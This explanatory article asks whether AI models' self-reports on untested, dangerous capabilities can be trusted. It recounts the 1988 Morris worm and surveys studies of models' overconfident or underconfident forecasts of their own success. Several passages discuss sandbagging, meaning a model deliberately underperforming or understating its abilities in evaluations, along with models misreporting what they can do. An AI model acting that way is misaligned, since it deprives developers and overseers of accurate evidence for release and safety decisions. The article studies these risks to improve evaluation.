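# Can an AI system be trusted to report its own untested capabilities?

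## What it means to report on an untested capability

A self-report is a statement that an AI model makes about its own abilities, or about what a tool it has made would do. Self-reports matter most where ordinary testing is incomplete, and some harmful abilities can't be fully tested safely. For example, a program that copies itself from computer to computer shows its full effect only once it is loose on a real network, when the harm has already begun. In such cases, the people deciding whether to release a model may have little evidence besides the model's own estimate.

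The problem is older than AI models, and its clearest early case had a human author.

### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, wrote a worm, a program that travels between computers on its own. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was, and he wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he had the worm check each computer for an existing copy and leave the machine alone if it reported one. Because other programmers could protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. As a further safeguard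 against copies building up, a copy died whenever someone shut the computer down, which typically happened every week or two.

Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and soon found that it was reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected. Computers around the country crashed or froze. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. The Second Circuit estimated that dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Computer Security* (1989) that the worm had infected up to 6,000 computers within hours but had done no permanent damage. A Cornell commission could not confirm the 6,000 and said only that the number was "surely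 in the thousands", according to the university newspaper's account, which Comer passed on in *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989). The commission found no evidence that Morris had meant the worm to replicate out of control.

A little arithmetic shows how much hung on one number. Suppose the worm has already reached every machine it can, and each copy then contacts an infected machine *r* times a day. One contact in seven adds a copy. Shutdowns remove copies at a rate *d*, which is 1/7 per day if people shut their machines down once a week. The average number of copies per machine, *n*, then changes at the rate

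dn/dt = (r/7 − d) × n

and it shrinks only while *r* stays below 7*d*. With weekly shutdowns, that allows each copy less than one such contact a day; with fortnightly shutdowns, less than one every two days. Above that line, copies produce more copies and the growth is exponential. The real worm was nowhere near so quiet: each copy went back to attacking other machines every few minutes.

The check also worked badly. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the check tended to fail when several copies reached a machine at about the same time, or when the machine was already busy. Extra copies made machines busier, which made the check fail more often. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, describes the one-in-seven rule slightly differently from the court. In his account, one copy in seven skipped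 the check altogether and so became "immortal", though the arithmetic is about the same.

Morris could not have found the contact rate by reading his code, because it depended on how many machines each copy could find, which machines trusted which, and how heavily people were using them. Those conditions existed together only on the Internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. A test on a small private network would have misled him. A copy skipped machines it had marked as infected and cleared those marks only after twelve hours, so with few machines to find, it would soon have run out of targets. The Unix pioneer Doug McIlroy, a character witness at Morris's trial, argued similarly in a mailing-list message quoted by G (2017) that a test on an isolated network would have "proved" the worm safe, because everything would go quiet once the worm had infected every host. This probably goes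 too far, since a few busy machines might well have exposed the faults in the check. A simulation could also have warned Morris how sharply the outcome depended on the contact rate, but he would have had to supply either the rate itself, which he had wrong, or a map of the network to derive it from.

The Cornell commission accused Robert Morris of "reckless disregard" of probable consequences, and it is hard to disagree that somebody releasing a worm should expect some kind of trouble. But he could not find out how much trouble without releasing it. Reading the code did not quickly reveal this either. Eichin and Rochlis report that by the morning of 4 November, the teams working on the worm had reconstructed the program and knew that it destroyed nothing, but still had no idea why it had spread so fast.

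### A model in the author's place

Now suppose an AI model writes a self-spreading program during a test and states that the program would spread through a typical company network within an hour. Nobody has run the program.

That statement contains two claims. The first is that the model can write working programs of this kind. The second is that this particular file would do what the model describes on that kind of network. The first can easily be true when the second is false. Morris, for example, was right that he could write a worm but wrong about what it would do.

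They also call for different evidence. A file stays as it is, and people who distrust its author can take it apart or run it somewhere safe. A model's ability is harder to pin down, because it shifts with the tools and instructions that people give the model, and one working program proves only that the model succeeded once. On the other hand, the ability depends mostly on the model and its equipment, whereas the effect of a worm depends on thousands of computers that the model has never dealt with. So a model might be a fair judge of what it can write and a poor judge of what the result would do. (It might also be the other way round, if the program is simple and the model has never tried to write one.)

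Whichever claim is at issue, its value turns on three questions. Can the model know? Will it say what it knows? Can anyone check?

Here, a model "knows" what it can do if its statements match the outcomes, so that it gives high odds to the tasks it goes on to solve and low odds to the ones it fails. This definition requires no theory of machine minds. Morris wrongly predicted what his program would do, even though he had written it himself, had tested part of it, and had every reason to get the forecast right, since a string of crashes was bound to attract the attention he was trying to avoid. His mistake shows that writing a program doesn't guarantee knowing its effects, but it doesn't measure how accurately AI models predict their own success. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

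A model could also estimate its ability accurately but report a different estimate. It might overstate its ability, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test or understating what it can do. Improving the model's knowledge of its abilities does not prevent this misreporting, and a candid model can still be mistaken.

If testers can safely run the program and count the machines it reaches, the model's opinion is at most a convenience. If they can't, they have no way to tell a true statement from a sincere error or a lie. They could score the model's predictions on tasks that are safe to run and assume it will be equally accurate on tasks that aren't. That assumption needs defending, because the dangerous tasks may differ from the safe ones in exactly the respect that makes prediction hard. A network of 60,000 machines differed in this way from anything Morris could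 have set up in a laboratory.

### How untested is "untested"?

People use "untested" for quite different situations. In the most extreme, nobody has tried anything. For example, the model may have described a computer worm it could write, but not written it. Everything in the report is then a prediction, including the claim that the model can write the worm at all.

More often, somebody has tested parts of the capability but not the whole, as Morris had. The Cornell mail logs that Eichin and Rochlis cite show tests of one of his break-in methods from 19 October 1988. On 29 October he seems to have tried sending the program files themselves through the mail system, which could not work, and he returned on 2 November with another method. His tests caught a broken part, as such tests usually do, but he could not learn from them what thousands of working copies would do to one another.

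Testers can go further and try the whole thing on a copy, say twenty machines set up to resemble an office, to see how the parts interact. They still don't know how the differences between the copy and the original would matter, such as the original's size, an old machine that nobody remembered to include, or staff who notice something strange and unplug the cable.

Last, somebody can try the capability in the real world, but even this tests only one version under one set of conditions. The GAO judged that a few changes to the Morris program could have led to widespread damage, and the events of November 1988 did not test those other versions.

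A model's claim that an untested tool would work can go slightly or very far beyond the evidence, depending on how far testing got.

### The basic terms

Capability is what a system can do when its users or testers draw out its best performance, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model that refuses every plain request for malicious software, but writes the software when someone splits the job into innocent-looking pieces, has the capability but little propensity. The distinction matters for self-reports because a model that says "I wouldn't do that" is describing its propensity, and only "I couldn't do that" is a claim about its capability.

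Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing budget and training to bring out a model's full performance. A model that fails a programming task when it has one attempt and can't run its code may pass when testers let it run the code and try fifty times. The report "I can't do this" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the elicitation method.

Testers do this work in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated so that nothing inside it can affect outside systems. For example, an analyst opens a suspicious file on a simulated computer with no network connection, then deletes the simulated computer. Even friendly programs need a sandbox. Between 1979 and 1981, researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory built worms to do useful work, and Spafford notes that some of these "did 'get away' during the tests". A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network for practising or measuring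 attacks. It might hold a mock company with staff accounts, a mail server and a customer database to steal.

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain access or control. The Morris worm carried one for "finger", a service that gave out information about a computer's users. The worm sent finger more text than the program had room for, and the excess overwrote part of the computer's memory so that the machine began taking commands from the sender. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. As far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, only the worm's author had identified the finger flaw when the worm struck, so it was a zero-day by today's usage. The worm also exploited a flaw in the mail program, but that was not a zero-day because several people had reported it to the program's maintainers years earlier.

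Cyber classifiers are filters that block dangerous cyber requests or actions when the public uses a model. If a customer asks for a program that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom, the filter stops the exchange. Testers often switch these filters off to learn what the model could do for somebody who got past them.

### What developers decide with an evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out a sophisticated computer attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry overview from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers first work out with specialists how a harm could occur (threat modelling) and then choose among three kinds of assessment.

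Comparing the new model with an older one takes the fewest resources. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant tests than one the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new one is acceptable too. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers look for bottlenecks, the missing skills that hold attackers back, and check whether the model supplies them. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish. A low score needs a second look, according to the same overview, because the model may have refused the questions or may have been sandbagging.

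Many developers use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release or further assessment of the risk. Their published safety frameworks name in advance the capability thresholds that trigger these steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the cyber thresholds then in force. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model could reach the "Critical" level by finding and developing working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. Magic, a smaller developer, set one of its thresholds at a model that would give an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

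No developer can directly test whether a model would help an undergraduate with a million dollars attack a power grid, so developers test for other abilities instead. Meta's framework did this openly. The outcome it was meant to prevent was an automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and the ability it listed as the sign of this was professional-level success in "capture the flag" challenges, which are contest puzzles where the solver breaks into a prepared machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Jackson and colleagues complain that many thresholds rest on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios that are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. Someone has to judge how much solving these puzzles implies about breaking into a guarded network with people watching it, and asking the model then starts to look attractive.

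## How accurately models predict success before trying

Researchers can test how well a model predicts its own success by asking it, before each task, for the probability that it would succeed. This probability is its in-advance confidence. The model then attempts the task, and the researchers mark the result. After enough tasks, they can compare the model's predictions with its results.

A model predicting its own success can overestimate or underestimate how often it will succeed overall, and it can also fail to distinguish the tasks it will solve from the ones it won't. Researchers measure these errors separately because a model that is prone to one may largely avoid the other.

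### Overconfidence and AUROC

Overconfidence is the average probability of success a model states minus the share of tasks it solves. Discrimination is the model's ability to tell tasks it can solve from tasks it can't, and its usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

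Suppose a model forecasts ten tasks and then attempts them, with these results:

| Stated probability | Tasks | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The average forecast is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.82. The model solved five of the ten tasks, so its overconfidence is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

AUROC compares each of the five solved tasks with each of the five failed ones, which makes 25 pairs. In 12 pairs (4 × 3), the solved task had 0.9 and the failed one had 0.7. In 11 pairs (4 × 2 + 1 × 3), both tasks had the same number, and each counts as half, for a total of 5.5. In the remaining two, the failed task had the higher number. AUROC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70.

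AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the model had forecast 0.67 instead of 0.9 and 0.25 instead of 0.7, matching the shares of tasks it solved, its overconfidence would have been zero and its AUROC would still have been 0.70. A model that has learned which tasks are harder, but not how often it fails, can therefore rank tasks fairly well and still overstate its chances on every one. Conversely, a model that forecast 0.5 for all ten tasks would have had no overconfidence, but its forecasts would have been useless for choosing between tasks.

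Some researchers also report the Brier score, which is sensitive to both kinds of error. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Forecasting 0.5 for every task gives a score of 0.25. The model in the example scores 0.32, which is worse, even though its forecasts contain information about which tasks are easier.

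### Early work on short questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could judge answers they had just produced, and could predict from the question alone that they would answer correctly. To get these predictions, they added an extra output to the model and trained it to give the probability that the model would answer correctly.

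When trained only on trivia questions, this output also helped identify which arithmetic, story-completion and programming questions the model could answer. But its probabilities on these new subjects were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the model was right. Its ability to rank questions by the model's chance of success carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than the accuracy of its probabilities did. The same problem is likely when extrapolating from safe tasks to dangerous ones.

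### Three experiments on programming

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) moved from short questions to programming tasks, some of which take dozens of steps.

Their simplest experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from a public collection called BigCodeBench. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Before trying a task, each model had to reply with only a percentage, its chance of solving the task. The prompt included a warning that failing the task later would be a very serious mistake. The model wrote the code in response to a separate prompt.

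Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose. Their ability to distinguish the tasks, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve as well, though most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be better at predicting its own success. The Claude trend is based on a handful of models, and the experiment doesn't explain it.

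In the second experiment, models could earn money by accurately judging which programs they could write. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. If the model declined, it neither gained nor lost money. If it accepted, it wrote the code and gained $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for a faulty one. It then saw the result and its running total before the next offer.

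To build the contracts, the researchers collected 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They listed all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks and filled each place with a task of the right kind, so half of the contracts were within a model's ability. They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining every contract, while judging every contract correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

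The ten tasks from the worked example show why overconfidence costs money here. A model that gives six tasks a 0.9 chance of success and the other four a 0.7 chance takes all ten contracts if it maximizes expected profit, because both probabilities are above one half. It gains $5 and loses $5, so it breaks even. If it were more cautious and took only the six tasks rated at 0.9, it would gain $4 and lose $2, making a $2 profit without ranking the tasks any better.

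In the experiment, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than at the first, mainly because they turned down more work and only slightly because they ranked tasks better. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers, which is the ideal rate. GPT 4.1 barely changed and earned about nothing, even though its prompt included an explicit instruction to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence. Several smaller models became worse at ranking tasks as they gained experience, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models despite being larger. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 0.5.

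These percentages do seem to match what models choose. Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all of a model's decisions fitted a simple rule of accepting contracts above some cut-off probability. The models were also risk-averse, so the cut-off was higher than one half and a small drop in confidence led them to refuse many more contracts. Their bad choices came from percentages that were too high.

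The contract experiment has a weakness as a test of self-knowledge. On nearly every task, either all the models succeeded or all of them failed, so a model could have done well in the experiment with only a general sense of which programming problems are hard and no privileged knowledge of itself.

The third experiment tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command or a short program. After each call, it estimated the chance that it would eventually succeed, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its work.

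For most models, the estimates did not improve as the model got to know the task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than at the first step for only four models, all from OpenAI. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence had risen quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on the tasks they went on to fail, so the estimates separated the two groups less clearly.

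Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, forecast their own success about as well as the other models or worse. These were OpenAI's o1 and GPT 5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, all run with reasoning switched on. Their lack of advantage was also unexpected, because a model that has learned to catch its own mistakes ought to be good at noticing that a job is going badly.

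These results have several limitations. In the first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast. Few people who care about accuracy would use a reasoning model that way, and it might have forecast better with time to think, although the third experiment gives little reason to expect so. There was also no human comparison, and most people judge their own chances poorly too. Most importantly for release decisions, none of the tasks was dangerous. Barkan and colleagues suggest testing forecasts on dangerous tasks, for example by asking models whether they could write harmful code that a monitor would miss.

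### Newer models and harder tasks

The newest models in those experiments date from 2025. Later studies have mostly set harder tasks, and they too found overconfidence.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 difficult software repairs. Before each repair, a separate copy of the same model read through the project, without being able to run or change anything, and estimated the chance of success. The estimates from Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of the repairs. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which is unsurprising since nearly all its estimates were close to 100%. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.62 and 0.64, but with only 100 tasks, the margins of error for both extend down to about 0.5, so they may not have done better than guessing either.

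Showing the copy a finished repair did not improve its predictions. Discrimination was slightly lower for all three models than before the work began, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is. For one repair that failed, a copy of the model had estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and named the detail most likely to go wrong, while another copy, shown the finished code, estimated 82%.

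Their results for the middle of a job seem to contradict the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, whereas the Sonnet models had grown more confident. Differences between the set-ups may explain this. Barkan and colleagues had the working model estimate its own chances as it went along, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy inspect the work and told it to look for signs of confusion. The drop in Opus 4.5's estimates did little to help predict failure, because they fell slightly further on the repairs that succeeded than on those that failed.

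Command-line work is closer to what a hacker does, since it involves setting up servers, handling files and running programs by typed commands. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on two sets of such tasks from the descriptions alone. GLM-5.2, a large model with openly available weights, overstated its success by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Two models small enough to run on a personal device overstated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, "token-auth-websocket", GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

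The hardest test used mathematical problems with no known solution. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions. They later excluded those that turned out to be already settled or badly stated, which left 87. The model's estimates of its chance of success averaged 61.7%, so it would have settled about 54 if they were accurate. It settled nine over the following three weeks, with copies working in parallel.

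The model's Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, but its AUROC was 0.714. It settled three of the eight problems it had rated between 0.8 and 0.9, and only two of the 42 rated below 0.6. With only nine successes, the usual formula gives an error of about 0.2 in either direction for this AUROC, but the ranking was probably better than chance. The model often went wrong by treating a promising first step as nearly a whole proof. For example, it gave itself a 90% chance on one problem, then reduced the problem to a set of inequalities it could not establish.

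Some of this overconfidence comes from the study's design. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 0.5 or more, so problems it had overrated were bound to be overrepresented. A tester who asks a model to name the most dangerous things it could do will get a list with the same flaw.

The table puts some of these forecasts side by side, ordered by how often the model succeeded.

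| Model | Tasks | Share solved | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Command line, easier set | 73% | 13 points | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line, harder set | 62% | 15 points | not given |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line, easier set | 42% | 38 points | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Difficult software repairs | 22% | 77 points | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line, harder set | 22% | 41 points | not given |
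| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 10% | 51 points | 0.71 |

Overconfidence tends to be larger where success is rarer, though these results come from different models doing different work and don't establish an exact relationship. Suvarna and colleagues saw a mild version of this pattern in each of their three models, which lowered their forecasts on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

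This makes the forecasts hard to correct, although correction is easy when testers have results from the same kind of task. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of success on finished repairs, and the typical gap between stated and actual success shrank from 0.42 to 0.01. But if a tester measured 13 points of overconfidence on routine tasks and subtracted 13 points from a forecast for a much harder, dangerous task, the result would probably still be far too high. To subtract the right amount, the tester would need to know how often the model succeeds at the dangerous task, which is what the forecast was meant to estimate.

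If a model overstates its abilities, the developer may waste effort guarding against things the model can't do, but a low forecast for something it can do is more dangerous. Kaddour and colleagues pooled all the models' estimates from before, during and after the work. For failed repairs, 62% of the estimates were 0.7 or higher, while for successful repairs only 11% were below 0.3, so low estimates of real abilities were the rarer mistake. But these were ordinary software repairs, where the models had no obvious reason to sandbag, and missing dangerous abilities 11% of the time would be a lot.

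### Underestimates and unreliable feedback

On easy questions, many models underrate themselves. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions from 20 subjects and asked each model what share it would get right in each subject. Eleven guessed too low on average, including several released in 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 6 percentage points too low, and Claude Opus 4.7 was more than 22 too low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 93% of the questions correctly but had predicted only about 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

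This is partly because a model that gets 93% right can overestimate its score by at most 7 points but underestimate it by up to 93. That can't explain an error of 68 points, though, and it would be unwise to treat a model's low estimate of its own ability in a whole field as evidence that it lacks the ability.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that current systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, mostly overestimated how long a task would take them. People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take. A model can thus overestimate both its chance of finishing a task and the time it will need.

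*LADDER* mainly tested whether models can learn about themselves from the reactions of users, who are often wrong. Each model answered 50 questions in a session, and a simulated user replied to every answer. The user reliably corrected mistakes in three subjects, but in the others it might accept a wrong answer or just sound unsure. The model then read the record of the session and estimated its accuracy again. For 15 of the 18 models, the new estimates were further from the truth than the ones they had given without a record.

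Yin and colleagues then gave three of the models the same 398 questions with controlled feedback. They scored each model as 1 minus the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 with correct feedback and 0.715 when 30% of the feedback was false. Missing feedback also lowered scores. When Yin and colleagues simply counted the marks, correcting false marks helped less than filling in missing ones.

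All 18 models repeated their true scores perfectly when given them. This should make people more suspicious of accurate self-reports, because a model that has seen its own test results can recite them whether or not it can judge an untested ability. Even an accurate record may not help much with new questions. In a further test, a model's past results in each subject predicted its later answers better than one overall average did in only two of six set-ups.

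The users were simulated and the questions had fixed answers, so real conversations might teach a model more, or less.

### Training models to judge themselves

Training might help models that forecast badly when simply asked. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system, which is a simpler choice than naming a probability.

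To find the right choices, Yang and colleagues had each model try every question five times. A mathematics question counted as within the model's ability if at least one attempt was correct. A multiple-choice science question required at least three correct attempts, because those answers are easier to guess. They then compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the right choice, sometimes with a written reason. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasons, made a choice, and received a reward of +1 for a right choice or −1 for a wrong one.

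Reinforcement learning mostly worked better. Yang and colleagues scored the choices by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 on which a model can't do well by always choosing to solve. Across six models, mathematics scores rose from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89. Science scores rose less, to 0.57–0.69.

Training models to copy the bare choice destroyed much of the ability they were learning to assess. On average, they kept only about a third of their performance in mathematics and a fifth in science, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it. Yang and colleagues noticed this because they tested every model again after training. A developer who trains a model to be candid about its abilities would have to do the same, or the model might report abilities it has lost.

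A model can predict its overall success rate accurately and still misjudge individual questions. One fine-tuned model chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, and 81.8% were within its ability. But only 79% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had chosen to solve every question.

Models' skill at predicting their own success carries over to some extent to tasks they never trained on, which is what matters for untested capabilities. Without training, two small models chose to solve all 722 programming problems they were given. After training on mathematics or science alone, they began to delegate some, and the best scores rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and from 0.41 to 0.63. Their choices also matched their own record more closely than an unrelated model's record, so they had learned more than which problems are hard in general.

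These scores are well below the ones in mathematics, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that cause most concern. The training also needs thousands of graded attempts, which developers can't collect for a harmful task they dare not run. They would have to rely on training from safe tasks carrying over to the harmful one.

### Cyber tasks

No published study appears to have asked models to forecast their own success on cyber tasks and then checked the forecasts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) comes closest. It had models estimate how well other AI agents had done on three public sets of cybersecurity tasks. The estimates were good, with calibration errors between about 2 and 4 percentage points, but the models could see the other agents' results and a description of the agent they had to estimate. Estimating from known results is much easier than predicting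 from a task description alone, and a developer with a new model and an untested ability has no such results to use.

The missing experiment would be easy to run, because these task sets already include scoring and a tester would only have to ask the model for its percentage chance of success before each attempt. Developers would learn whether overconfidence is as common in hacking as in programming. The experiment couldn't show whether models can predict the effects of a finished tool on other people's computers. All the forecasts above were about whether a model would complete a task, but Morris completed his program and still misjudged what it would do once released.

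## Where a model's knowledge of its own abilities comes from

A model that ranks tasks by its chance of success better than chance would predict may know nothing about itself, because a general sense of which tasks are hard would be enough. Its report is more useful than an outsider's only if it knows something about itself that an outsider with the same records would miss. Researchers call this privileged access. For example, a person with a toothache knows about the pain before her dentist does.

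If a model has no privileged access to its own abilities, a developer would lose nothing by asking a different model about them, and that model might have less reason to mislead. Privileged access would let the developer learn things from the model that no test record contains, which matters for untested abilities because they have no such record.

### A contest between two models

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned the question into a contest, which runs as follows:

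1. Choose two models, A and B, of roughly similar ability that answer many questions differently.
2. Record how A behaves on thousands of prompts, and turn the records into questions with known answers.
3. Train A on these questions, and train B on the same number of them.
4. Give both models new questions about A's behaviour and compare their accuracy.

If B does as well as A, then A's forecasts need nothing beyond the records and general knowledge. If A does better, it has probably used something B lacks. But A might just be the better learner, so the researchers then swap the roles.

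Binder and colleagues asked about small features of short answers. For example, a model might have to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and, in a separate conversation, predict the second letter of its completion. If it completes the phrase with "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The models could not write out their working before predicting. The new questions came from six collections of prompts that neither model had trained on, though the kinds of features were the same as before.

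After training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model overall, was correct 31.8% of the time after being trained on Llama's behaviour. When the roles were swapped, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training examples would probably not have closed the first gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

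A further experiment tested whether the models had simply memorized a description of themselves. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed how it answered but included no questions about its own behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, whereas predictions from a memorized description would have matched the old behaviour better.

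The advantage disappeared on longer answers. Models did no better than guessing the most common response when predicting the tone of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behavior on this task correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. The training did not clearly improve results on less familiar tests of self-knowledge, such as a model coordinating with a copy of itself.

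Predicting the second letter of a word is very different from anything a developer needs to know before a release. Before the special training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer, so questioning a model without that training doesn't reveal even this much.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubt that it is fair to compare Llama's predictions of its own behavior with GPT-4o's predictions of Llama. The two models differ in design and training data, which alone may explain why GPT-4o predicts Llama badly. A better comparison would use a near-twin of the model being predicted, with the same design and data but a different random starting point. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some near-twins, on grammar and word prediction. For each pair of sentences, they measured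 which one a model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. A model's stated judgments matched a near-twin's probabilities about as well as its own.

These models were not trained to predict themselves, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier one. But it leaves open how much of its 17-point lead Llama would keep against a twin. The objection applies less to the changed-behaviour experiment, because that experiment compares a model with its own earlier version.

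### Habits that nobody described to the model

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to have certain habits without ever describing those habits to them, then asked the models about the habits. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three set-ups from that study. One model learned from examples to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Another learned to write software with security flaws. A third learned a game in which it had to get the other player to say a particular word without saying the word itself.

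The models could often name what they had learned. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the gambling model described its attitude to lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes a model trained on flawed software: "The code I write is insecure".

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated all three set-ups on open models. After they adjusted a very small part of each model, it described its habit correctly in every answer about risk, 85% of answers about code, and 56% or 66% of answers about the word game, depending on the word. Adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity worked about as well. This makes the result less mysterious, because a push toward risk could make a model choose gambles and also make it more likely to say "risk" when asked about its preferences, without the model examining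 anything. The effect was also narrow, since the pattern for risk produced correct descriptions of insecure code only about a fifth of the time.

In a related experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions by giving each feature of the options a randomly chosen weight. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This result is harder to explain away because the models could not have learned these weights from text about AI, so they must have had some access to how training had changed them.

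But these were all habits instilled by recent, concentrated training. A model that reports its code is insecure is describing what it tends to write, whereas the most worrying abilities are often ones that nobody deliberately trained into the model or has seen it use.

### Forecasts that would fit any model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models' knowledge of tendencies they already had. They used nine public evaluations on topics such as bias, lying under pressure and ability in different subjects. They tested six small and medium-sized models, plus three of the strongest (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), which they ran both with and without reasoning.

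Each evaluation yields a set of measured rates. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the researchers recorded, for each subject, how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back. The model then predicted its rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated.

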